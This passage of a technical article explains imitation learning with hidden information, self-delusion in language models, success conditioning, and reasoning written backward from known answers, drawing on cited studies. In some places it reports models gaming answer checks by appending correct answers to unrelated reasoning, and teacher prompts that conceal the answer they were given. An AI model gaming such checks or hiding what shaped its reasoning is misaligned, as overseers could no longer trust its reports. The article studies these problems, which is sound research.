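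In a simplified version, every quantity is 0 or 1. The driver combines the visible information with the tail light and always earns a reward of 1. In each visible situation, the driver accelerates half of the time in the recordings. A student that copies these frequencies earns 0.5 on average. Unlike in Poisoned Doors, the student has no safe alternative, because every other policy based on the visible information also earns 0.5.

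The criterion uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects:

1. Draw arrows between the action, the reward and everything that influences them, including hidden factors.
2. Delete the arrows that leave the action. Any remaining association between action and reward comes from factors that influence both.
3. Look for a set of factors, all visible to the student, that accounts for this association completely, so that action and reward become independent once their values are fixed.

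If such a set of factors exists, a student can earn the same rewards as the expert by copying how often the expert takes each action given those factors. If none exists, no method can guarantee this from the diagram and the recordings for every system that fits the diagram, though particular numbers in the recordings may still make it possible.

The tail light fails the test because it affects both the driver's action and whether that action is good. If it affected only the action, the student could not predict the driver's individual choices, but copying how often the driver takes each action in the situations the student can see would still work. For the same reason, a teacher's choice between two equally good words is harmless, while its choice between doors is not. In both cases there is mutual information between the teacher's choice and something the student cannot see, but only in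 the case of the doors does that hidden fact also affect the reward.

### When the student can find out in time

A student can sometimes infer a hidden factor that affects the reward. A walking robot, for instance, can infer friction from its own slips. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) work out when such inference lets a student catch up with the expert over a long episode. In their setting, a hidden context, such as which door is the good one, stays fixed throughout the episode. They measure the gap between the two as the expert's average reward per step minus the student's.

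Poisoned Doors becomes such a problem if the same door stays good for 100 rounds and the student remembers the results. The student still imitates best by copying the averaged expert, but the average now covers only the possibilities that fit the results so far. If door 2 proves poisoned, the student chooses between doors 3 and 4, and once it finds the good door it stays with it. It opens one poisoned door on average, so it earns 1.96 per round against the expert's 2, and the difference shrinks with more rounds.

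This works if the history eventually reveals everything about the context that matters for the expert's choices, and if early mistakes are recoverable. Swamy and colleagues measure recoverability by the most the expert could lose in recovering from any single mistake. In the long run, a student that trains on its own attempts falls behind the expert by at most this amount multiplied by the error that remains in its imitation late in the episode. If the amount is 5 and the error is 0.01, for example, the gap is at most 0.05 per step.

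Their bound for a student that trains only on recordings of the expert adds up the errors from the whole episode, including those made before the student could have known the context. They proved that such a student does this badly on some problems. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It treats hidden information that the history fully reveals as if it were not hidden, but its bound on the gap still grows with the square of the episode's length when the student cannot consult the expert during training.

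Swamy and colleagues tested the difference in a game with five levers, one of which is correct throughout an episode. After each pull, the student receives feedback on whether the lever was correct, but the feedback is sometimes wrong. After 2,000 pulls, students that trained on their own attempts matched the expert at every noise level except the one where the feedback was random. Students that trained on recordings matched the expert at some settings and failed at others only slightly different. When they failed, they kept pulling whichever lever they chose first and were right a fifth of the time.

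They found a similar contrast with a simulated running robot. The expert knew the target speed, while the student could sense only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. A memory of the last five steps made the student worse on average when it trained on recordings, but caused no such sharp decline when it trained on its own attempts.

These guarantees concern the average over a very long episode, so we can infer little from them about how quickly the student catches up. With the levers, every pull provides evidence, whatever the student intended. In Lighthouse, the evidence is at the end of the corridor. The student never learns to go there on purpose, so it gets there eventually, but only by wandering.

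Math problems are closer to Lighthouse than to the original Poisoned Doors, because the question determines the answer. The student can find the solution by doing enough work, so its own reasoning can supply the missing history. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* reports measurements consistent with this. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model continued from part of an attempt that had originally succeeded, it reached the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 99% for a copy that had the solution in its prompt. On attempts that had failed, having the solution raised accuracy by 40 percentage points. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the gain on failed attempts was 17 points (from 50% to 67%), so the more capable student depended less on the hidden solution.

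In the smaller model's training, however, only 28% of attempts ended in a correct answer, and most of the others ran out of space before giving any answer. The teacher's advice therefore went mainly to attempts in which the student had not found the solution. If these attempts resembled the failed ones in the test, they were also the ones in which the student was least able to work out why the advice was right.

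## How a model comes to believe its own guesses

A student that cannot see what the demonstrator knew can at best copy the demonstrator's average behaviour. Each action it picks then becomes part of the history from which it predicts what comes next. In recordings of the demonstrator, every action was a clue to what the demonstrator knew, and nothing in those recordings teaches the student that its own actions provide no such clue. The student therefore treats its own action as evidence about the world, an error that Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

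### The prize and the frog

The smallest example is a game with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert learns which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model then trains on records of the expert's games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that gets opened. The model is a faultless predictor of the expert. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

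Now the model plays the game itself. It samples a box from its own prediction, and suppose it picks box 1. It then applies the same reasoning as before:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1.

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize. It would have done the same if it had picked box 2. The correct probability is 1/2, because the model chose between the two boxes at random. More records of the expert would not help, because the expert opens the box with the prize in every one.

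### Seeing an action and choosing one

The correction uses the do-operator, a notation from the study of causes. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. Anyone who sees that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, unless they set the time themselves, because then the season had no influence on it. Conditioning on d means observing that the sprinkler ran for d minutes, and do(d) means setting it to run for d minutes.

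In the box game, the prize's location caused the expert's choice but had no influence on the model's. Let o be what the player finds in the box. The two ways of updating are then

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) for the expert's action, and

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a) for the model's own.

They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have acted this way. Before the box is open there is no o yet, and the results are:

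| After the model picks box 1 | Pick treated as the expert's | Pick treated as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the prize is in box 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Probability that the prize is in box 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Predicted chance of finding the prize | 1 | 1/2 |

Choosing between the columns requires knowing whether the pick depended on where the prize was, or the other way around. If a host put the prize into whichever box the player named, the player would be right to be certain that the prize was there. The records would look the same in both cases, so the model cannot learn from them which one is true.

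### A wrong belief and a wrong action

Self-delusion concerns what the student concludes after it acts, unlike the imitation gap, which concerns the action it takes. In a single round of the box game, correcting the delusion wins no extra prizes, because the student picks at random and succeeds half of the time either way. The delusion does harm when the student acts again on its false conclusion.

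Ortega and colleagues show this with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the student pulls arm 3 at random and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the probability that arm 3 is the best becomes

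(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3.

If the student treats the pull as its own, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out and the probability for arm 3 falls from 1/5 to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 1/13. The deluded student's probability instead rises from 1/5 to 1/3 after the loss, because the supposed choice of an expert counts six to one in favour of the arm and the loss counts only three to one against it.

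Ortega and colleagues print three 20-pull runs for the deluded student. In one, the student pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. One of the other two settled on the best arm. When the student treated its pulls as its own, all three runs ended up mostly on the best arm.

The same mechanism explains why some students in Swamy and colleagues' lever game kept pulling whichever lever they had chosen first. Swamy and colleagues cite earlier reports of self-driving systems that kept repeating their last steering or braking action. They also found that students trained on recordings coped with a wider range of feedback noise when the expert made more mistakes. This result fits the formula. If the expert found the best arm only 40% of the time, its choices would be weaker evidence, and the loss on arm 3 would lower that arm's probability from 20% to 18%.

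### The same error in text

For a language model, the actions are the tokens it writes and the observations are the tokens that users or tools supply. Ortega and colleagues let θ stand for whatever human writers knew or intended that does not appear in the text. A model trained on human writing learns to infer θ from every word, which is correct as long as a human wrote all of them. If the model wrote the second word itself, the factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) should drop out, just as P(a | θ) did, but ordinary next-token prediction keeps it.

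In the contest problems described earlier, one of three substitutions works and the question does not show which. A model trained on write-ups by someone with the answer key picks one at random, say the second, and writes that it simplifies the equation. In the write-ups, such a sentence appeared only where it was true, so once the model's own sentence is in its context, the probability it gives to this substitution being right rises from 1/3 to nearly 1. Its next lines then assume that the simplification worked. A hedged guess would be much weaker false evidence, because writers who put "perhaps" before a step often did not know whether it was right either.

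*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper, guesses "Maxwell", and then treats Maxwell as the known author.

Experiments on language models show this kind of behaviour, though none isolates the cause. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) reports that GPT-4 wrongly denied that 9677 is prime and then supported this by writing that 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately, it answered correctly that 13 is not a factor. GPT-4 and ChatGPT gave their yes or no in the first token more than 95% of the time, so the explanation usually came after the answer.

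Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then showed it advice from a fictitious second model and asked for a final answer. In some conditions the prompt showed the model's first answer, and in others it replaced that answer with "xx". The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer. This looks like self-delusion, because a model's own earlier answer adds no information about the city. But the study measures confidence as the probability of giving the same answer again, which cannot distinguish a stronger belief from a tendency to repeat text in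 the prompt.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) comes closer to testing the difference between an observation and an action. Tsui placed the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this difference.

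Some of Tsui's tasks are as easy as 1 + 1, where no writer has hidden knowledge, so self-delusion in the strict sense cannot be the whole explanation. Tsui blames the training data, because the median example in typical chat data sets contains no words of correction. The difference shrank by 76% after fine-tuning on 5,306 examples that contained corrections. The planted errors also exaggerate the problem. When Tsui showed models their own natural mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4% to 11%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch most of the others.

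### Training on the student's own actions

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is to let the student act during training and to use a different error signal for each kind of token:

1. Draw the hidden fact θ at random and show it to the expert but not to the student.
2. The student gives a probability to each possible action and then samples one, which goes into the history.
3. The expert reveals what it would have done at this point. The student's loss is −log of the probability it gave to that action. Nobody carries out the expert's action, so this signal is counterfactual.
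4. The environment responds to the action the student did take. The student's loss is −log of the probability it gave to that response. This signal is factual.

The method works because the student chose every action in the history without seeing θ. Across many training games, these actions reveal nothing about θ beyond what the responses already revealed. In the box game, a student that opens box 1 finds a frog half of the time, so it learns to predict a prize with probability 1/2. Its loss on the expert's next action is lowest when

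P(a) = Σ P(a | θ) P(θ | do(past actions), observations), summed over θ.

Sampling from this sum is equivalent to drawing a value of θ from the student's current beliefs and then doing what the expert would do if that value were true. This procedure is Thompson sampling, an established method of learning by trial and error. After the loss on arm 3, for example, the student acts as if arm 3 were the best only one time in 13, and it gradually moves to the arm that pays.

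Thompson sampling does not include a deliberate search for information. The wandering imitator in the Lighthouse corridor was in effect already a Thompson sampler, drawing a new guess about the goal at every step, so correcting its delusion would not have shortened its walk.

The recipe closely resembles DAgger, an older algorithm in which an expert labels situations the student reached by itself. DAgger was designed to teach students how to act in situations missing from the recordings, and a student that already predicts the expert perfectly gains little from it. Ortega and colleagues point out that when the expert has information the student lacks, training must include the student's own actions, however good its predictions are.

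On-policy self-distillation has nearly the same structure, because the informed teacher scores text that the student wrote. By this argument, it should teach less self-delusion than fine-tuning on finished write-ups, even though the imitation gap remains. None of these works tests that prediction.

This kind of training can't be done from recordings alone, because a recording doesn't show what would have happened if the student had acted differently from the expert. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial solution for students that can practise in the environment but cannot consult the expert. The student first explores and learns to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds. It then uses this to estimate the hidden fact in each recording, and learns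 what the expert does given that estimate. In three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft whose engine controls might be swapped, the method matched DAgger in two and came close in the third.

### Learning from what actually happened

Douglas and colleagues show that a model can also lose the delusion without any expert to consult. Let s be the result of an action. From the expert's records, the model learns to predict s with probability

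Σ P(s | a, θ) P(θ) π(a | θ) / P(a),

where π is the expert's policy. If it retrains on its own actions and their real results, it learns

Σ P(s | a, θ) P(θ).

The weight π(a | θ) / P(a) disappears because the model's actions don't depend on θ. The model doesn't need to see θ, but θ must vary independently of the model's actions, and the results must be real.

One test of this used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game and five were random. The experts knew the whole code and could flip one switch each turn. A small model trained on their games became almost certain that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches. It scored 1.39 on a measure of delusion, the score a model would get for being certain of an event with a true probability of 1/4. After the model was trained on its own games, labelled by whether the lock had really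 opened, its score fell to 0.18.

Yet the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model had learned to treat its guesses as guesses, but it was barely better at finding the code. The expert data was still useful, since a model trained only on random play opened 0.05% of the locks.

Training on a model's own output does not always help. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text enters a later training corpus, learning from it only confirms the delusion. The padlock games came with a label from outside the model, but an unchecked claim that Maxwell wrote the paper has no such label. Reinforcement learning from checkable answers falls in between, because the final answer gets real feedback but the individual steps usually do not.

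### Asking for a lucky result

A second way to go wrong starts with asking the model for a good outcome. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) proposed training a model to predict actions from the situation and the reward that followed, so that even a mediocre attempt is a correct example of how to get a mediocre result. The well-known Decision Transformer (2021) applies this idea with the type of network used in language models. The user asks for a high total reward, and the model outputs the actions that tended to precede one.

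Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails when results depend partly on chance. In their example, the recorded player chose each of three actions a third of the time. One is safe and always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half of the time but loses 2.5 on average. Of the records that ended with a reward of exactly 1, two thirds show the safe action and one third the gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 copies these proportions and earns

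(2/3)(1) + (1/3)(−2.5) = −0.17.

The request excludes every record in which the gamble lost, so the model acts as though it could choose to win. More data would not change the proportions. Ortega and colleagues describe this as another form of self-delusion. The user chose the goal, but the model treats it as an observation and draws false conclusions about hidden facts.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably reach a requested goal only if knowing that the goal was reached would not change the predicted response to any action. Their method, ESPER, sorts the recorded attempts into groups that carry no information about luck, then replaces each attempt's return with its group's average. The gamble is then labeled −2.5, so a request for 1 selects only the safe action. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling game,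 from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), which also tries to separate luck from what an agent controls, credits Paster and colleagues (2020) and Štrupl and colleagues (2022) with earlier counterexamples.

The newest analysis is more favourable to the general idea. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that imitating one's own successes exactly never lowers the success rate, even when outcomes depend partly on luck. But the improvement can be tiny. If two arms succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the player starts by choosing evenly, imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

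The guarantee holds only if "success" means what the designer wants to maximise. If that is a high average reward, a reward of exactly 1 is a poor definition of success. So is a reward above a very high threshold, which in Russo's simulation favoured arms with erratic results over a reliably good one.

Luck can enter text generation through facts that the question leaves out, although Russo treats generation as free of this kind of luck because each new token is simply added to the text. If a model guesses an author's name and happens to be right, training on successful answers keeps both the guess and its confident wording.

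Conditioning on success can also make a model act as if its later moves will be worse than they are. Douglas and colleagues describe a game of three card choices in which three diamonds in a row always win, and starting with a heart wins half of the time whatever follows. Random players who start with a diamond usually fail to play two more, so only a third of the winners started with one. A model that copies the winners therefore starts with a heart two times out of three, even though it would always have followed a diamond with two more. If it retrains on its own wins, the share of diamond openings rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining leads to the best policy if the model initially tries every action at least sometimes.

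### When the delusion does not arise

If the input already identifies the hidden fact, the student's own actions add no information about it. For example, a model with the paper's title page in its prompt doesn't have to guess the author. Similarly, if a label marks the box that holds the prize, conditioning on the pick and treating it as an intervention give the same prediction. Ortega and colleagues think many practical tasks come close to this.

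The delusion is also small when the environment soon corrects it. Vuorio and colleagues describe a driver who slows down because the forecast mentioned ice. A student who hasn't seen the forecast may conclude from its own high speed that the road is clear, but if the car soon skids, that evidence can outweigh the conclusion. The delusion is worst when the expert always acts on its knowledge and the environment gives only noisy feedback.

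When a model writes fiction, its own statements can properly determine what is true in the story. If it writes that the prize is in the left-hand box, the prize is there.

A math question also determines its answer, but a model that cannot work the answer out is in practice in the same position as the player in front of the closed boxes. A model may therefore handle its own steps correctly on problems it can solve and still treat guesses as knowledge on harder ones.

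## Reasoning written backward from a known answer

When a model fails to solve a problem, a common remedy is to show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. This produces backward reasoning, or rationalisation, in which the writer starts from the conclusion and looks for steps that support it. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built this idea into a training method that many later methods followed.

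### How STaR works

STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", starts from a set of questions with known answers and a few examples of written-out reasoning. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. For each question it got wrong, the developers add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes new reasoning.
3. The developers keep every trace that ends in the correct answer and delete the hints, so a hinted trace looks like an unaided one.
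4. They fine-tune the original model on these traces and use the result in the next round.

One example showing the model how to use a hint asks where people put their grapes just before checking out. The hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. The reasoning given is that the answer should be the place where groceries go before the checkout, and that of the five choices the cart makes the most sense. It doesn't explain why "fruit basket" is wrong.

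Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy was 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. On grade-school math, accuracy was 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them, but hinted traces covered only 0.5% of the training questions. Hints helped most visibly with addition. After one round, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from less than 1% to 32%, and the model learned to add numbers of different lengths at the same time instead of one length after another.

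In addition problems, a correct sum is good evidence of correct reasoning, because the reasoning follows a fixed procedure and a wrong step usually leads to a wrong sum. In multiple-choice questions, a correct answer is much weaker evidence. Zelikman and colleagues found reasoning traces that only restated the question, such as one that justified the answer "increased knowledge" by saying that learning about science increases knowledge. In a variant that kept some hints in the training data, the model wrote that people wait for flights at airports and then gave the hinted answer, "train station".

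The method is still in use. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a teacher the student's failed draft and the correct answer. The prompt describes the answer as "a checking hint, not evidence" and tells the teacher not to mention having been given it. Mendes and colleagues gave their model a similar instruction for the contest problems.

### Why the right traces do depend on the answer

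There is a principled argument for choosing training traces with the answer in hand. Let q be a question, a its correct answer and r a reasoning trace. A model that reasons before answering gets the answer right with probability

p(a|q) = Σ p(r|q) p(a|q,r), summed over all traces r.

If we read the answer off the end of the trace, p(a|q,r) is 1 for traces that end in a and 0 for the rest. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, ask how training should change the model to raise log p(a|q). The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity inside it divided by that quantity, and the gradient of p(r|q) equals p(r|q) ∇ log p(r|q). Together these give

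∇ log p(a|q) = Σ p(r|q,a) ∇ log p(r|q), with p(r|q,a) = p(r|q) p(a|q,r) / p(a|q).

The model should therefore imitate traces drawn from p(r|q,a), the posterior distribution over traces given the question and answer. Drawing such traces and then making them more likely are the two alternating steps of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for learning when part of the data, here the reasoning, is missing. If both steps are exact, the average log-probability of the correct answers never falls. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) describes chain-of-thought reasoning in the same way and trains a model to sample from the posterior.

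An easy way to sample exactly from the posterior p(r|q,a) is to have the model attempt the question without seeing the answer, then discard every attempt that ends in a wrong answer. An attempt has trace r and survives with probability p(r|q) p(a|q,r), while the overall probability that an attempt survives is p(a|q). Dividing the first by the second gives the posterior.

The drawback is that the method can require many attempts. Getting one correct trace takes 1/p(a|q) attempts on average, or 50 for a question the model solves 2% of the time. If the model never solves the question, the method produces nothing. Phan and colleagues reduce the sampling required by storing one correct trace per question and replacing it whenever a new unaided attempt succeeds.

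### Why showing the answer gives different traces

A model with the answer in its prompt samples from a different distribution, g(r|q,a). It predicts what a writer would produce after seeing the answer and a request to justify it. Such writers rarely try a method they know will fail. Nothing in the procedure makes g match the posterior, and discarding wrong answers hardly helps, because nearly all of these traces end in the right answer.

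Zelikman and colleagues write p(r|x,y) for the distribution of reasoning traces r they get by adding a hint, where x is the question and y is the answer. The posterior is normally written the same way, but the two distributions are different. The first conditions on the prompt stating the answer, while the posterior conditions on an unaided attempt arriving at it, so they give different traces.

A worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each problem has four equally plausible methods, only one of which works, and the question doesn't show which. A model picks a method without testing it 80% of the time and is then right in a quarter of cases. In the other 20% it tests all four methods and is always right. Its accuracy is

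0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 40%.

Half of the model's correct attempts come from guessing and half from testing. If it trains on these attempts, it will test 50% of the time and score 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 62.5%.

Now suppose we give the model the answer first, and 95% of the resulting traces just name the working method and apply it. All the traces are correct, but a student trained on them will choose a method without testing it 95% of the time. The student doesn't have the answer, so in those cases it picks one of the four methods at random. It scores 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 1, or about 29%, which is lower than before training.

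STaR uses hints only for the questions that the model failed. In this example, 40% of the traces would then be unaided successes and 60% would be answer-shown traces:

| Training traces | Share that test the methods | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 20% | 40% |
| The model's own correct attempts | 50% | 62.5% |
| Traces written with the answer shown | 5% | 29% |
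| Own correct attempts, plus answer-shown traces for failed questions | 23% | 42% |

The result depends on the 95% figure, which is an assumption. Training on answer-shown traces would improve the starting model if more than 20% of them tested the methods, and would work better than training on the model's own successes if more than 50% did. The example also leaves out the main benefit of hints, because the model could solve every question unaided after a few more attempts. If it could never solve them unaided, answer-shown traces might be the only ones available for training.

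Even the exact posterior contains lucky guesses. In half of its correct attempts, the model asserts a method without testing it, and the student learns from those attempts too. But testing succeeds four times as often as guessing, so each round of training multiplies the odds of testing by four. After a second round, the model would test 80% of the time and score 85%.

In practice, lucky guesses can be a more serious problem than reasoning written from a known answer. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling unaided attempts more randomly instead of giving hints. This produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and training on them made the model worse. Phan and colleagues used a stronger model, PaLM 2-M, and also saw right answers for wrong reasons, but on most tasks these didn't prevent improvement. On grade-school math, training on correct unaided attempts gave 77.9% accuracy,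 against 53.5% for STaR. Their version of STaR also differed in other ways, such as reusing the same traces for many training steps, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of hints alone.

In principle, a developer could correct answer-shown traces by weighting each one by p(r|q) p(a|q,r) / g(r|q,a). In the four-method example, a trace that tests the methods would need to count 19 times as much as one that doesn't. Phan and colleagues tried a version of this in which the answer-informed writer, called the guide, also learned from the weighted traces. Short traces tended to get higher weights, and in some runs the traces shrank until they were empty.

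With careful tuning they could sometimes avoid this, but then the guide learned to write ordinary unaided reasoning and paste in the correct answer at the end, whether or not it followed from the reasoning. These traces would have passed a check of the final answer. In one run, the guide's text differed from the unaided model's by about 0.9 bits over all of the reasoning and by about 61 bits over the final answer.

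### What answer-shown traces look like

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, an open model, write reasoning for the same 935 math problems with and without the answer in its prompt, and kept only the correct traces. With the answer shown, 47.4% of the traces stated it within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% of the unaided ones. Half of the answer-shown traces had stated the answer by 30% of the way through, and half of the unaided traces by 59%. The answer-shown traces were also shorter, with a median of about 18,000 characters instead of 25,000.

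An early answer doesn't prove that the writer skipped the work, because a solver can guess early and check afterwards. More than a quarter of the unaided traces also contained an early answer. But the two prompts differed only in the answer and the request to reach it, so these must have caused the shift. The shift also affected training, since students trained on the answer-shown traces solved fewer problems.

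*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tests how much teachers depend on the answer in their prompt by replacing the correct answer with a random wrong one. Teachers given answers this way ended up at the wrong answer four to five times as often as teachers that used a learned prompt. In one example, the right choice was C but the prompt named A. The teacher argued that A was correct and that this ruled out the other three. If a teacher can justify a wrong answer equally well, its justification is poor evidence that its reasoning found the right one.

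### Three measures of dependence on the answer

These comparisons raise the question of whether a writer who knows the answer can write as if they didn't. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied this using questions that users had asked chatbots, along with polished answers from a large model. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, received each question Q with its answer A and wrote a reasoning trace R leading from Q to A. The answers were full replies, so they usually didn't contain a single number that the trace could copy.

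They use the term "anchoring" for the dependence of a trace on the answer, and measure it in three ways.

**Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's distinctive vocabulary that also appears in the trace:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) min(n_R(w), n_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) n_A(w).

The sums run over the content words w of the answer that don't appear in the question. Here n_R(w) and n_A(w) are the number of times w appears in the trace and in the answer, and idf(w) gives rare words more weight. If an answer has two such words with weights of 2 and 3, and the trace contains only the second, the score is 3/5.

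**Trajectory anchoring** measures how much easier the trace is to predict, word by word, for a model that can see the answer:

A_traj = average over t of [H(next token | Q, R up to t) − H(next token | Q, A, R up to t)].

H is the entropy of the model's prediction. If the model predicts four equally likely next tokens without the answer and only two with it, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, so that position contributes 1 bit. Peng and colleagues estimated the average from five points in each trace.

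**Probabilistic anchoring** runs in the other direction and measures how much the trace reveals about the answer:

A_prob = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)], limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Here ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token. If the model encodes the answer at 2 bits per token given only the question, and at 1.5 bits per token given the trace as well, the score is 0.25.

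A high score on this last measure isn't always a defect, because good reasoning should make its conclusion more predictable. Trajectory anchoring comes closest to measuring the mismatch that matters for training, because it compares the writer, who had the answer, with the student, who has to continue the same text without it.

### Instructions to hide the answer

Peng and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy. One prompt told the writer not to reveal or hint at the answer in its reasoning. A harsher version added that any leak would bring punishment from "the Almighty Ruler". They put the scores on a common scale on which 0 is the average raw score of traces written without the answer, and 50 is the midpoint of the methods they compared:

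| How the writer worked | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the answer, with no request to hide it | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Had instructions to hide it | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Had instructions to hide it, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Planned with a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Instructions to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in vocabulary but increased trajectory anchoring, by 10.9% for the harsher prompt. Peng and colleagues conclude that suppression makes the dependence on the answer less visible but deeper. They liken this to the effect described by ironic process theory, which holds that people who try not to think of a white bear must keep checking for the thought, and so think of it more. A model that must not reveal an answer may likewise have to keep track of it at every step.

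The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the comparison suggests. Probabilistic anchoring fell under both prompts, so only one of the three measures shows the effect. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the harsher prompt raised trajectory anchoring by only 1.6%. It also produced a slightly larger share of traces that scored low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring than the prompt with no instruction to hide the answer did. The effect largely disappeared from an earlier measure when Peng and colleagues recalculated its scores against traces written without the answer.

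They also had two other models rate how answer-driven 500 of the traces looked. One model rated the traces with hidden answers slightly higher than the ordinary ones (3.59 against 3.56), and the other rated them slightly lower (4.38 against 4.48).

The proposed mechanism is untested. Peng and colleagues list experiments that could support it, such as checking whether the model attends more to the answer when told to hide it, but leave them for later work. A simpler explanation may be that text written to avoid stating an answer is hard to predict for a reader who doesn't know that answer.

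A safer reading is that instructions to hide an answer remove little of its influence. But wording matters in some settings. When Lee and colleagues told the writer to derive the result before stating it, the share of traces with an early answer fell from 47.4% to 36.0%, a little over halfway back to the unaided level. Their prompt told the writer what work to do, whereas the prompts Peng and colleagues tested mainly told it which words to avoid.

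### Planning with a skeleton

Peng and colleagues' own method also gives the writer something to do. It is called Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning and has two stages:

1. The model reads the question and the answer and writes a numbered plan, the skeleton. Each line has one of eight tags (planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation, summary, backtracking, reflection or branching) and a short description of the step. The description may say "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5".
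2. The model writes the full reasoning from the skeleton, with one paragraph for each line.

The answer stays visible in both stages, but the writer is meant to follow the plan rather than the answer. Compared with the neutral prompt, this method lowered trajectory anchoring by 29.8% and the other two measures by more than a fifth. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered trajectory anchoring by only 12.4%.

Most of the dependence on the answer remained with the skeleton method. In raw units, trajectory anchoring was 2.3 for traces written without the answer, 31.5 for the neutral prompt and 22.8 for the skeleton method. The finished trace also changed substantially when Peng and colleagues swapped in a different answer to the same question.

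Peng and colleagues bound how much a skeleton can reveal. A choice among eight tags carries at most 3 bits, so the tags of a ten-step skeleton carry at most 30 bits, plus whatever its length and descriptions reveal. That is little compared with a long reply, but it is more than enough to encode an answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which is a whole number from 0 to 999 and takes only 10 bits. The bound also covers only the skeleton, and they acknowledge that the writer of the second stage can still take information directly from the answer.

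Students trained on these traces did better than those trained on the alternatives. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests with replies judged by a model, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 after training on neutral traces, 52.8 with the harsher hiding prompt and 56.3 with skeletons. The score rose to 59.5 when the traces came from a larger model fine-tuned to write in the skeleton format. On long conversations, the hiding prompt lowered the score from 38.2 with neutral traces to 33.0, while skeletons raised it to 39.4 and the larger model's traces raised it to 41.2. On contest math, all of these students did much worse than the same model before training.

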